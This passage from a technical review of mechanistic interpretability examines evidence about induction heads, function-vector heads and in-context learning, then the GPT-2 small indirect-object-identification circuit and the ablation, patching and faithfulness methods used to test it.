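The alternative explanation that worried them most was that the window might be when a model learns to combine heads across layers in general. Other mechanisms would then appear at the same time as induction heads, and researchers could wrongly attribute their effects to induction heads. Later papers have often left out these reservations. Muşat and colleagues, for instance, cite the work as having traced most of transformers' in-context learning to induction heads.

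### Removing the heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, a test the 2022 study lacked for large models. Unlike that study, they measured few-shot accuracy, which is how accurately the model answers after seeing a few worked examples. They ranked heads by induction score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages over other text. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

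In one task, models saw ten labeled sequences of letters and had to label a new one. The label was "Foo" if the sequence repeated a pair (X H X H) and "Bar" if it was random (Z E W F). Llama-3-8B was right 91.3% of the time. Removing the 1% of its heads that ranked highest as induction heads, about ten of 1,024, lowered accuracy to 59.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing random heads lowered it to 85.9%. In InternLM2-20B, accuracy fell from 88.1% to 73.4% without the top induction heads and to 86.9% without random heads.

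Induction heads also mattered for ordinary language tasks. When Llama-3-8B had to judge whether a sentence was subjective, removing 1% of the heads cut the benefit it got from ten examples by 63.8%, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. Most other tasks showed a similar pattern, but a hate-speech task in Llama-3-8B did not.

Removing a head takes away everything it does, so the damage cannot show which of its operations the model needed. So Crosbie and Shutova also tried leaving the heads in place and blocking only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the letter task fell to 65.3%, nearly as low as with the heads removed. This is better evidence than removal alone that the attention pattern matters. But in the letter tasks, the blocked tokens included the examples' labels, colons and line breaks, so the block would also have disabled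 a head that read the labels for some purpose other than copying them.

They cautioned that their experiments could not show that induction heads were the only mechanism involved, and by then researchers already had another candidate.

### Function-vector heads

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024), Todd and colleagues found attention heads whose outputs seem to represent the task, such as "give the opposite". They averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, then summed the averages to get a function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make a model do the task without useful examples.

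Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They identified function-vector heads by activation patching. For each task $t$ they computed a head's average output $\bar a^t$ on normal prompts. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and measured how much inserting $\bar a^t$ helped:

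$$S_{FV} = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ a := \bar a^t) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer. For example, a prompt might contain the pairs "hot: cold, up: down, wet: dry", followed by "big:". If the three answers are shuffled, a model might give "small" a probability of 0.05. If inserting one head's average output raises this to 0.12, the head scores 0.07 on that prompt. Its overall score is the average over many prompts and tasks.

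In each model, Yin and Steinhardt classed the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads and the top 2% by function-vector score as function-vector heads. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The scores were still correlated. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high on function-vector score.

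This correlation can distort an ablation even when the two groups don't overlap. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads. A researcher who removes the 100 heads with the highest induction scores will probably also remove many of the 20 function-vector heads, and losing those could explain any fall in accuracy.

To prevent this, Yin and Steinhardt used what they call ablation with exclusion. They removed heads in order of induction score but skipped any in the top 2% by function-vector score, then did the reverse. They tested the models on 19 tasks that they had not used to score the heads, with ten examples in each prompt.

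Removing induction heads without exclusion did more damage than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found. With exclusion, removing induction heads from models above one billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two kinds of head grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, they mattered about equally, so a study of only small models could easily have missed the difference.

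The result for induction heads is strong evidence against the claim that large models need them for few-shot tasks in general, but they may still contribute. Removing a component tests whether the model needs it when the rest of the model is intact, and other heads can compensate for the loss, as they do for head 9.9 in GPT-2 small. Exclusion also leaves in place any head that scores highly on both measures. If the model needs such a head, ablating it doesn't establish whether the need is for induction, the function vector, or something else.

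The result for function-vector heads is partly expected, because they were selected for improving answers on few-shot tasks, while induction heads were selected for where they attend in random tokens. Testing on new tasks rules out simple circularity and shows that the function-vector heads' effect carries over from one few-shot task to another. But the score used to select them measures only their effect on the output, not what operation a head performs or how it derives the task from the examples.

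The two ablation studies also used different kinds of tasks. In the letter task, the right answer is always a label already in the prompt, so copying from an earlier example can help. Many of the tasks in the later study need an answer that the prompt doesn't contain. Induction heads could therefore matter a good deal for labelling sequences but very little for naming opposites. However, Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude function-vector heads, so some of the damage they measured may have come from removing those.

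### Two measures under one name

Much of the remaining conflict arises because researchers use "in-context learning" for two different measures. Olsson and colleagues used it for the fall in loss between early and late tokens, while most other researchers use it for few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt measured both and renamed the older measure "token-loss difference". In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Removing function-vector heads had the larger effect on few-shot accuracy.

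Copying earlier text lowers the average loss on late tokens, but it can fail when a model must infer a task from examples, so the two measures of in-context learning can differ. Copying helps with late tokens because names and phrases recur in ordinary text, and a model has more to copy from the further it has read. Olsson and colleagues illustrated this with the opening of *Harry Potter*. After the sudden change in training, their models were much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They were worse at the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". Copying explains both changes. With the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", however, copying what followed an earlier country gives the wrong capital.

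In the original data, a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters had roughly the same token-loss difference after the sudden change, about 0.4 nats. Olsson and colleagues called this strange. Larger models are far better at learning tasks from examples, so a measure that hardly changes with size is unlikely to track that ability.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" distinguished two meanings of in-context learning: few-shot learning, and predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. It used the second because that meaning didn't depend on a selection of tasks. The finding that small models need induction heads to predict later tokens better still holds, but it was a mistake to read it as a finding about few-shot learning.

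### Suppressing copying during training

Removing a head from a finished model doesn't show whether the model needed that head during training. Yin and Steinhardt examined public training checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, and those scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that induction might help models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. If so, a model prevented from learning to copy should have trouble learning tasks from examples.

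Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this with a training method called HAPAX. During training, they ignored the model's error on any token that an induction head could have predicted because the same pair of adjacent tokens had already appeared in the context. This excluded 31.7% of tokens from the loss, though they remained in the model's input. They trained a one-billion-parameter model this way and an ordinary model on the same data.

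The method suppressed copying. At step 5,000, the ordinary model repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy and the HAPAX model with 13.3%. For a third model, the researchers ignored as many tokens as for HAPAX but chose them at random. That model reached 93.5%, so the drop in copying came from which tokens they ignored rather than how many.

They then gave both models 34 tasks that copying shouldn't solve, such as translating a word or naming a capital, with five examples each. Average accuracy was almost the same, 20.6% for the ordinary model and 19.5% for HAPAX. But some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When they kept the right answer out of the examples, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% and HAPAX scored 22.1%. The difference was statistically significant on 28 tasks, and HAPAX did better on 26 of them. Part of its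 lead may come from the ordinary model copying wrong answers from the examples. Both models began to improve on these tasks at about the same point in training.

Token-loss difference would have been misleading. It rose suddenly in the ordinary model but got worse during HAPAX training, even as HAPAX learned to do the tasks. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated it using only tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden rise in the ordinary model disappeared.

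These results are strong evidence against the idea that the sudden arrival of strong induction heads is a necessary stage. They are weaker evidence that models need no induction at all, because HAPAX did not eliminate it. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached an induction score above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with one in HAPAX. A stricter version, which also ignored tokens similar to ones that copying would predict, suppressed copying further. When the right answer was kept out of the examples, this version still beat the ordinary model on 16 of the 26 tasks where the two differed significantly. Accuracies are low throughout. The main comparison uses a single run of each model, though two further runs and a larger pair of models showed similar trends.

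A high induction score isn't enough to identify an induction head. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest scores, six lowered the logit of the token they attended to, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model. In another experiment, Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer with a previous-token head from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained one. The highest induction score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, so part of a head's score may come from its random starting weights.

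HAPAX gives better evidence of why induction heads exist, and so of their function in Larry Wright's sense, than any ablation of a finished model. When copying no longer reduced the loss, few strong induction heads formed. This is good evidence that they normally form because copying reduces the loss, but not that they form because they help with few-shot tasks.

### Adding copying to the training data

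Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite intervention. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with short snippets, each made of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. The snippets were common at the start of training and became rarer until they disappeared. Other models received snippets with the second half reversed, or a mixture of both kinds. All models of a given size used the same amount of computation, so the snippets replaced some ordinary text.

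The added copying brought little benefit. The models scored about the same on 14 standard benchmarks with and without the snippets. On 19 simpler few-shot tasks, the two smaller models also did about as well either way, but at one billion parameters the model trained only on ordinary text did best.

Sabry and Belz conclude that the snippets reliably increased induction-head activity without reliably improving few-shot learning. Their measurements support this for the two smaller model sizes, where the snippets produced strong induction heads in earlier layers. But at one billion parameters, the model trained on ordinary text had earlier and higher peaks in induction score than any other. It also did best on the simpler tasks, as one would expect if induction heads help.

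They also removed the highest-scoring induction heads in each layer and compared this with removing the same number of random heads. The table gives the change in score on the 19 simpler tasks, as a percentage of the intact model's score.

| Model size | Ordinary text: induction heads removed | Ordinary text: random heads removed | With copying snippets: induction heads removed | With copying snippets: random heads removed |
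|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5B | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1B | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models trained on ordinary text depended more on their induction heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that training on the snippets created several heads that could do the same job, so the model could lose some without much harm. A head can therefore have a high induction score even if the model hardly depends on it.

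The individual numbers are somewhat uncertain because the measurement is noisy. Removing random heads, for example, improved the smallest model's score by 17%. The selection of induction heads was also loose. In the models trained on ordinary text, only 3, 7 and 12 of the selected heads, from the smallest model to the largest, had a positive copying score. The experiment compared removing induction heads only with removing random heads, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from heads that also score highly for function vectors.

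### Copying tokens and copying words

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) argue that models copy in two ways. The word "waxwing", for example, may be split into three tokens, "w", "ax" and "wing". A token-level induction head copies these one at a time, while a concept-level induction head copies the meaning of the whole word and attends to its last token, where models tend to store that meaning.

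To find concept-level heads, they patched each head's output from a prompt that contained a repeated word into one that did not, just before the word's first token. They then measured how much this raised the probability of the word's second token. For a word whose first two tokens are "w" and "ax", a head that raises the probability of "ax" before the model reaches "w" probably carries information about the whole word. To find token-level heads, they measured how much each head raised the probability of the next token in a random sequence. The highest-ranking heads on the two tests were mostly different.

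When token-level heads were removed from Llama-2-7B, the model could no longer copy lists of random tokens, but it could still translate lists of words and give their synonyms and antonyms. Without concept-level heads, it got worse at those three tasks but could still copy random tokens. General harm to the model can't explain this pattern, because each removal impaired abilities that remained after the other. Two other models gave similar results, but the effect of removing token-level heads from Pythia-6.9B was less clear.

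Models could still copy lists of English words after either kind of head was removed, because each kind can do the job without the other. Testing only that task would therefore suggest that neither kind matters. Llama-2-7B, with 32 token-level heads removed, paraphrased a sentence it was prompted to repeat. Llama-3-8B, when prompted to repeat a Python loop, wrote a shorter expression that builds the same list.

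Concept-level heads also partly overlap with function-vector heads. In both Llama models, the head that scores highest for copying concepts also scores highest for function vectors, and the two scores are weakly correlated in all four models. But the two groups had different effects when Feucht and colleagues patched them between translation prompts. Patching concept-level heads changed which word the model translated, while patching function-vector heads changed the language of the answer.

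The dual-route account keeps part of the 2022 proposal. Olsson and colleagues had suggested that large models contain a "fuzzy" form of induction, which matches and copies similar things as well as identical ones, and concept-level heads fit that description. Feucht and colleagues report that other researchers call function-vector heads "symbolic induction heads". If the term is used that broadly, the claim that induction heads drive in-context learning is much easier to defend, but the heads it refers to no longer fit the original definition, which was matching and copying on repeated random tokens.

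## Patching and isolating the circuit that completes a sentence with a name

Induction heads are also part of the best-known circuit in a language model, the one GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence with a name. In this circuit, they seem to supply a position in the text rather than a copied token. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output, and other researchers have been testing it since.

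Indirect object identification is the task of completing a sentence like "Ann and Tom left the office, and Tom handed the key to" with the right name, here "Ann". On 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56. Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, rules out any name that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining one.

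### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching can show that a head matters, but not which later components use its output. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test one connection at a time.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether head A affects the query of head B, which determines where B attends. The researcher pairs the sentence about Ann and Tom with one that has three unrelated names, such as "Ruth and Carl left the office, and Paul handed the key to". The test then takes three steps:

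1. Run the model on both sentences and save the activations.
2. Run the first sentence again with A's output taken from the second, holding all other heads at their saved values. Record the query that B would now compute.
3. Run the first sentence once more, replacing only B's query with the recorded one. Let everything after B respond, and measure the logit difference.

If the logit difference falls, something A sends to B helps raise the right name's logit relative to the wrong name's. The receiver can also be the final residual stream, as in the test of head 9.9's direct effect on the logits. Holding the other heads fixed rules out a route through a third head, but the MLPs between A and B still respond, so a "direct" connection may run through them.

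### The 26 heads

Wang and colleagues began at the logits, found the heads that affect them directly, then looked for the heads that affect those heads, and so on. They sorted the heads they found into seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Proposed operation |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "Tom" to the next word, "left" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "Tom", find the first one and pass on its position |
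| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "Tom", attend to "left" and pass on the same position |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring this information to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "Tom" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Ann" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Output the name when the name movers are missing |

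The name movers and the negative heads had the largest direct effects on the logits, in opposite directions. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the negative heads' output, those heads scored almost as high as the name movers on the copying test. The negative heads lowered the logit of the name they received in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head.

Four heads in layers 7 and 8 strongly affected the name movers' queries. When Wang and colleagues patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "Tom" and less to "Ann". The researchers called the four heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the second clause, Tom.

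Wang and colleagues next tested whether the S-inhibition heads pass on the name to avoid ("Tom") or the place to avoid (wherever "Tom" first appeared). They patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Replacing both names with random ones but keeping their order preserves only the information about place. Swapping the first two names preserves the name to avoid but reverses the place. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

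| Information about the name | Original place | Reversed place |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

If $P$ is 1 for the original place and −1 for the reversed one, and $T$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or reversed name, the logit difference is roughly

$$2.31P + 0.99T$$

with an average error of 7% of the baseline. Place therefore matters more than twice as much as name. With both reversed, the model prefers "Tom" about as strongly as it had preferred "Ann". The place seems to be relative, because adding words at the start of the sentence made no difference.

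Information about the repeated name's place comes largely from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in their outputs from sentences with the place reversed caused at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its place caused less than 8% of that drop. This is good evidence that the induction heads do something here other than the copying that researchers named them for.

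### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues kept each of the 26 heads at the position where it was supposed to act. They replaced all other head outputs with averages over sentences that had three unrelated names and the same template. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ is intact, and let $M$ be the full model. The circuit is faithful if

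$$|F(M)-F(C)|$$

is small. It came to 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, which is where the often-quoted figure of 87% comes from. The MLPs stayed in place throughout. Removing all of them after the first layer reversed the model's preference, to −1.1, so the 26 heads reach 87% only with a great deal of help that the circuit doesn't describe.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out part of the mechanism, such as a second set of heads that does the same job. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to damage. For every set of heads $K$ in the circuit,

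$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $C\setminus K$ is the circuit with $K$ removed and $M\setminus K$ is the model with $K$ removed. There are far too many sets to try them all. Random sets and whole groups gave small scores, but a search that added heads one by one to make the mismatch as large as possible found sets with scores of up to 3.09, most of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues couldn't explain what the circuit was missing.

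Minimality requires every head to earn its place. For each head $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ for which

$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

is large. With the other three S-inhibition heads removed from the circuit, for example, removing 7.9 as well lowered the logit difference from 0.92 to 0.24, a score of 0.68. Every head scored at least 1% of the original logit difference, but two of the backups scored only just above that. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a head also passes if the circuit does better without it. With 9.9 and 10.0 already gone, removing 9.6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

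Faithfulness alone would have favoured a smaller circuit. Wang and colleagues tested one with 13 heads and no backup or negative heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did. The smaller circuit did worse on completeness when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads, though the adversarial search found similarly large failures in both circuits.

### Self-repair

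Researchers added the backup heads to the circuit because removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by only about 5%. The backups compensate for the missing heads, an effect called self-repair. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment and measured a larger drop of 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers and also held the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response accounts for some of the repair.

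The same thing happens in other models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed 1,209 factual statements. When they removed a middle layer, later components made up for about 70% of the loss. Another attention layer contributed more, and late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the model's top-ranked token lowered it less.

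Wang and colleagues guessed that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation, although it may have contributed in GPT-2.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads while models read ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head's direct effect falls by 0.8 and the logit falls by only 0.3, self-repair is $-0.3-(-0.8)=0.5$. They found self-repair in several model families. It was usually partial and varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

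Some self-repair comes from rescaling rather than from another head or neuron taking over. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the divisor is smaller and whatever remains is scaled up. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this may account for 30% of self-repair. It is probably not the main cause in the name task, because when Gong and colleagues held the divisor fixed, the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance.

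Ahmad and colleagues accept that the compensation occurs but dispute that the heads are backups. Instead of just removing a component, they varied its signal $\lambda$ along their scale, where 1 is normal and 0 is neutral. A later component's contribution often followed a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

When $\gamma$ is negative, the later component is a "counterweight", which already offsets part of the signal in a normal run. With invented values of $a=1.0$ and $\gamma=-0.4$, it contributes 0.6 normally and 1.0 when the signal is neutral. Someone who compared only those two runs might mistake the component for a backup, when only its input had changed. A true backup's contribution would stay small until the signal was nearly gone and then rise sharply.

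Most of their evidence comes from a true-or-false task in other models. In the name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. Some of the other three could be real backups. Components also often oppose each other without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other in five of seven model families, though not in GPT-2.

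Because of self-repair, the name movers are "necessary" for most of the logit difference only if later heads keep their normal outputs. Removing a component can therefore lead researchers to underestimate its role, and so can measuring only the intact model. Gong and colleagues proved that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component until something else fails. Researchers who call a component necessary should state what they removed, what they replaced it with, and whether the rest of the model could respond.

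Gong and colleagues also used self-repair to test whether the circuit was complete. They removed the name movers from both the full model and a circuit, then compared how much the logit difference dropped in each. When the circuit had no backups, the two drops differed by 0.47. Adding the backups that Wang and colleagues had named reduced this mismatch to 0.30. Adding eight heads chosen for how much their importance grew after the removal worked better, reducing it to 0.24, while eight random heads didn't help.

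### How the 87% depends on the method

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) measured the same circuit's faithfulness in several reasonable ways. Wang and colleagues had described connections between heads but tested the circuit by replacing whole head outputs. When Miller and colleagues replaced only the connections outside the circuit, and kept to the positions it specifies, the median score was well above 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does. This test matches the proposed circuit most closely, so an unsuitable method is an unlikely explanation for the result.

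Other choices moved the score too:

- Replacing outputs with values from a single other sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, although the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads.
- Ablating at every position, instead of only those outside the circuit, lowered the score.
- Averaging over a larger set of three-name sentences raised it.
- Sentences that name the giver first ("Tom and Ann left the office") scored higher than those that name the giver second.

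The circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's also depends on whether one averages or divides first. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 1.5. Averaging first and then dividing gives $2.25/2.5=90\%$. Dividing first gives 75% and 150%, which average to 112.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they divided first.

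The scores also vary widely between sentences. The middle half spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. So on many sentences the circuit doesn't behave much like the model, even though the two agree on average.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights implement a known program. One of its connections carries only the positions of tokens. Setting it to zero breaks the program, but replacing it with its value from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit only if working out positions counts as part of the task. In the name task, a circuit tested with zero ablation has to explain why the model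 expects a name at all, while replacing activations with their average over similar sentences leaves only the choice between names to explain.

The 87% figure therefore describes the circuit under one particular test. The score's sensitivity to method weakens comparisons between circuits more than it weakens the finding that these heads matter, because the method alone could produce a ten-point difference.

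### Formal tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, asked whether published circuits have the properties of an ideal circuit. They tested two circuits that researchers had built into transformers by hand and four that models had learned. The learned circuits were the name circuit, an induction circuit, a circuit that predicts variable names in Python documentation, and a "greater-than" circuit that completes phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

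Their three strict tests were:

- **Equivalence:** over many inputs, the circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often.
- **Independence:** with the circuit removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a random connection that the researchers had just added to it.

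| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-built circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name completion | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The only two learned circuits that passed any test came from toy models. A pass means only that the test found no clear violation, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a flawed circuit would pass. The equivalence test is also an odd measure of similarity, since it counts how often the circuit does better than the model but ignores by how much. A circuit would fail if it were always slightly worse than the model, but pass if it were much better on half the inputs and much worse on the rest.

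The failure on minimality is more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the name circuit's connections, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head in the name circuit contributes something. They tested heads rather than connections, and for each head they looked for other parts of the circuit whose removal would expose its effect. A connection that is redundant in the intact circuit can still matter once other parts are removed.

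The name circuit did much better against random circuits. It was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and removing it did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size. But when Shi and colleagues removed components by replacing their activations with values from altered prompts, removing the name circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to measure its quality.

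### Connections and operations

Patching gives good evidence that most of these heads affect the choice of name in sentences built from the 15 templates, and that information passes from the early groups to the S-inhibition heads and on to the name movers. The evidence that a group's name describes what its heads do is much stronger for some groups than for others.

The name movers have the strongest support, because tests of their weights directly showed that they copy. The S-inhibition heads have the next strongest. The experiment with altered sentences changed what these heads send and produced the predicted errors. However, Wang and colleagues did not know what makes these heads attend to the second "Tom", or exactly how they encode the position of the first "Tom".

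The evidence for the duplicate-token heads is weaker. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to earlier copies of a token even in random sequences, but head 0.10 does not. Wang and colleagues did not have time to check whether these heads' weights detect matching tokens and copy information about position. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 meet the usual definition of an induction head on random tokens. The circuit relies on them for information about position, but Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads provide it.

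"Backup name mover" is the least reliable label, because it describes how the researchers found the heads better than it describes what the heads do. Wang and colleagues chose these eight heads because they had the largest direct effects after the name movers were removed, excluding heads already in another group. Only four closely resemble name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends mainly to the first "Tom", and one attends to the second.

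Wang and colleagues also tested the explanation as a whole. If the model works by ruling out repeated names, it should make more mistakes when both names occur twice, as in "Ann and Tom left the office. Ann had a good day. Tom handed the key to". With the extra sentence, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "Tom" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors. This supports the proposed algorithm, but any model that ruled out repeated names would make the same mistake, whichever heads ruled them out. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Ann" as well as the second "Tom", which the original account didn't cover.

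## Testing a head's role on new prompts, tasks and ordinary text

A role inferred from one kind of sentence implies predictions about other text. If GPT-2 small completes the name task by ruling out every repeated name, it should have no basis for choosing when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues found that the model made more errors on such sentences but still preferred the right name more than three quarters of the time. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, investigated how the model does this and whether the circuit's 26 heads keep their roles.

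### Sentences that repeat both names

They added a clause that repeats the right name, as in "Ann and Tom left the office, and Ann was happy. Tom handed the key to". In a harder version, "Ann" appears three times and "Tom" twice. The table gives the average logit difference over 200 sentences of each kind.

| Times the right name appears | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
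|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | n/a |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

A logit difference of 2.12 makes "Ann" about eight times as probable as "Tom". The model's preference weakened with each repetition, which fits the idea that repeating a name makes the model less likely to predict it. The circuit's preference did not weaken in the same way, and with three mentions of "Ann" it was more than twice as strong as the model's.

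Nainani and colleagues traced this odd result to the way researchers test circuits. In the original sentences only "Tom" occurs twice, so the circuit includes the connections that carry information from the second "Tom" to the duplicate-token heads. In the new sentences "Ann" also occurs twice, but the connections from the second "Ann" lie outside the circuit, and the test replaces what they carry with an average. The circuit therefore receives a signal only about the repeated "Tom", which is always the wrong answer, and ruling it out leads to the correct name.

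In the full model, duplicate-token head 3.0, induction heads 5.5 and 5.9, and S-inhibition head 8.6 respond about equally to the two repeated names. Inside the circuit, they favour "Tom", and head 8.6 does so by more than two to one. The other three S-inhibition heads favour "Tom" even in the full model, which may be why the model still usually gets the answer right.

Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching on the new sentences and found the same heads in the same groups, with no new ones. Adding ten connections from the second "Ann", and another ten for the third, raised the circuit's logit difference to between three quarters and four fifths of the model's. The S-inhibition heads suppressed attention to either repeated name, so the researchers renamed them inhibition heads.

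They also found a possible tie-breaker. Both the model and the enlarged circuit did better when "Ann" came before "Tom", and head 2.2, a previous-token head, attended much more to whichever name came first. "Previous-token" is therefore an incomplete description of head 2.2, though the evidence that this head breaks the tie comes largely from its attention pattern. Most of the claims about what each head does held for these sentences. But the explanation that the model rules out every repeated name and outputs whatever name is left needs at least an extra rule for ties.

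### Inputs on which a circuit does worst

An average score can hide sentences on which the circuit and the model disagree completely. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for them in three published circuits. They combined 1,000 test prompts with 1,000 other prompts that supplied the replacement activations, which gave a million pairs for each circuit. For each pair they measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's output probabilities $p$ and the circuit's probabilities $q$,

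$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

which is zero when the two agree on every token.

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The name circuit did worst on an ordinary sentence in which Tiffany and Sean go to a house and Sean gives a basketball to someone. The model's top answer was "Tiffany", while the circuit's was "them". The replacement activations came from a sentence in which Samuel and Adam go to a garden and Daniel then gives a drink to someone, so "them" is a sensible ending there. Components outside the circuit probably carried that answer over.

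KL divergence covers every token, including the choice of a name over a pronoun, whereas Wang and colleagues proposed only an account of how the model chooses between two names. In two of the ten worst cases, the circuit still ranked the right name first. A milder version of the test is stronger evidence against their account, because it revealed errors in the choice of name itself. When the replacement sentence had the same place and object as the test sentence, average divergence fell, but in the worst cases the circuit confidently repeated the giver's name or produced a name from the replacement sentence.

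uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects bring in components that the circuit leaves out. Six of the ten worst cases involve a kiss or a necklace. However, four of those six use the same sentence about Erica and Justin, and the remaining four cases all involve a basketball, so the pattern could have another cause.

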